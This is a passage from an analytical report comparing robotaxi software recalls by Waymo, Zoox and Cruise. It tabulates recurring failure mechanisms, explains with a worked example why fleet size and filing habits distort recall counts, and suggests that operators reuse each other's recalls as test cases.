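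| Passing a stopped school bus | 25E084, then violations after the repair | – | – | Same outcome, with at least one new cause; the original defect may also have returned |
| Entering a closed freeway lane | 26E035, then 26E086 | – | – | Same outcome; the original defect may have returned, and the police roadblock suggests a new cause |
| Acting wrongly after losing sight of a person | Hidden officer (26E087) | Person lying beside the vehicle (25E037) | Person low in front of the car (23E086) | Similar mechanism at other operators |
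| Misjudging where another vehicle will go | Towed pickup (24E-013) | Car creeping out of a driveway (25E-029) | – | Similar mechanism at another operator |
| Trying not to obstruct others, at the expense of a safety rule | School bus (25E084) | Some of the lane crossings at intersections (25E090) | – | Similar mechanism at another operator |

None of these cases is a confirmed return of the same defect. Confirming one would require finding the original mechanism in logs from a vehicle with the repaired software. The similarities between operators are also tentative because they rest on short descriptions. Zoox's vehicle and Waymo's both acted wrongly after losing sight of a person, but Zoox's may have had a blind spot near its body, while Waymo's had no memory of an instruction.

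An operator's vehicles may have a fault even where the table shows a dash. Waymo's November recalls cover 4,488 vehicles and Zoox's smoke recall covered 105, so Waymo has far more chances to discover a rare failure. Suppose two fleets run identical software with 20 defects, each appearing once per million miles on average. If one fleet drives 10 million miles and the other drives 250,000 in the same period, the first will almost certainly encounter all 20 defects and the second about four.

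If each operator files one recall for every defect it encounters, the large fleet looks nearly five times worse by number of recalls. Per million miles, the large fleet has two recalls and the small fleet has about 18, so the small fleet looks nine times worse. Neither comparison is fair, because a recall covers a kind of failure, not each occurrence of it.

Filing habits distort the comparison further, because an operator that files readily will have more recalls than an equally safe one that doesn't. Zoox recalled its software after a single drive into smoke, whereas Waymo's recall over chains and gates followed at least 16 collisions. Zoox's recall over lane crossings covered several causes, for which another company might have filed three recalls. Some operators may repair a fault in a routine update without treating it as a safety defect. Waymo had repaired the school-bus defect by 17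 November 2025, but its Safety Board didn't decide on a recall until 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

Operators can still use each other's recalls as test cases, recreating the conditions in each new filing before their own vehicles meet them on the road. In May 2025, a Zoox robotaxi began to move with a fallen rider beside it, 19 months after the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian it had lost track of. Although the two designs differ, the test with a falling dummy would suit both.
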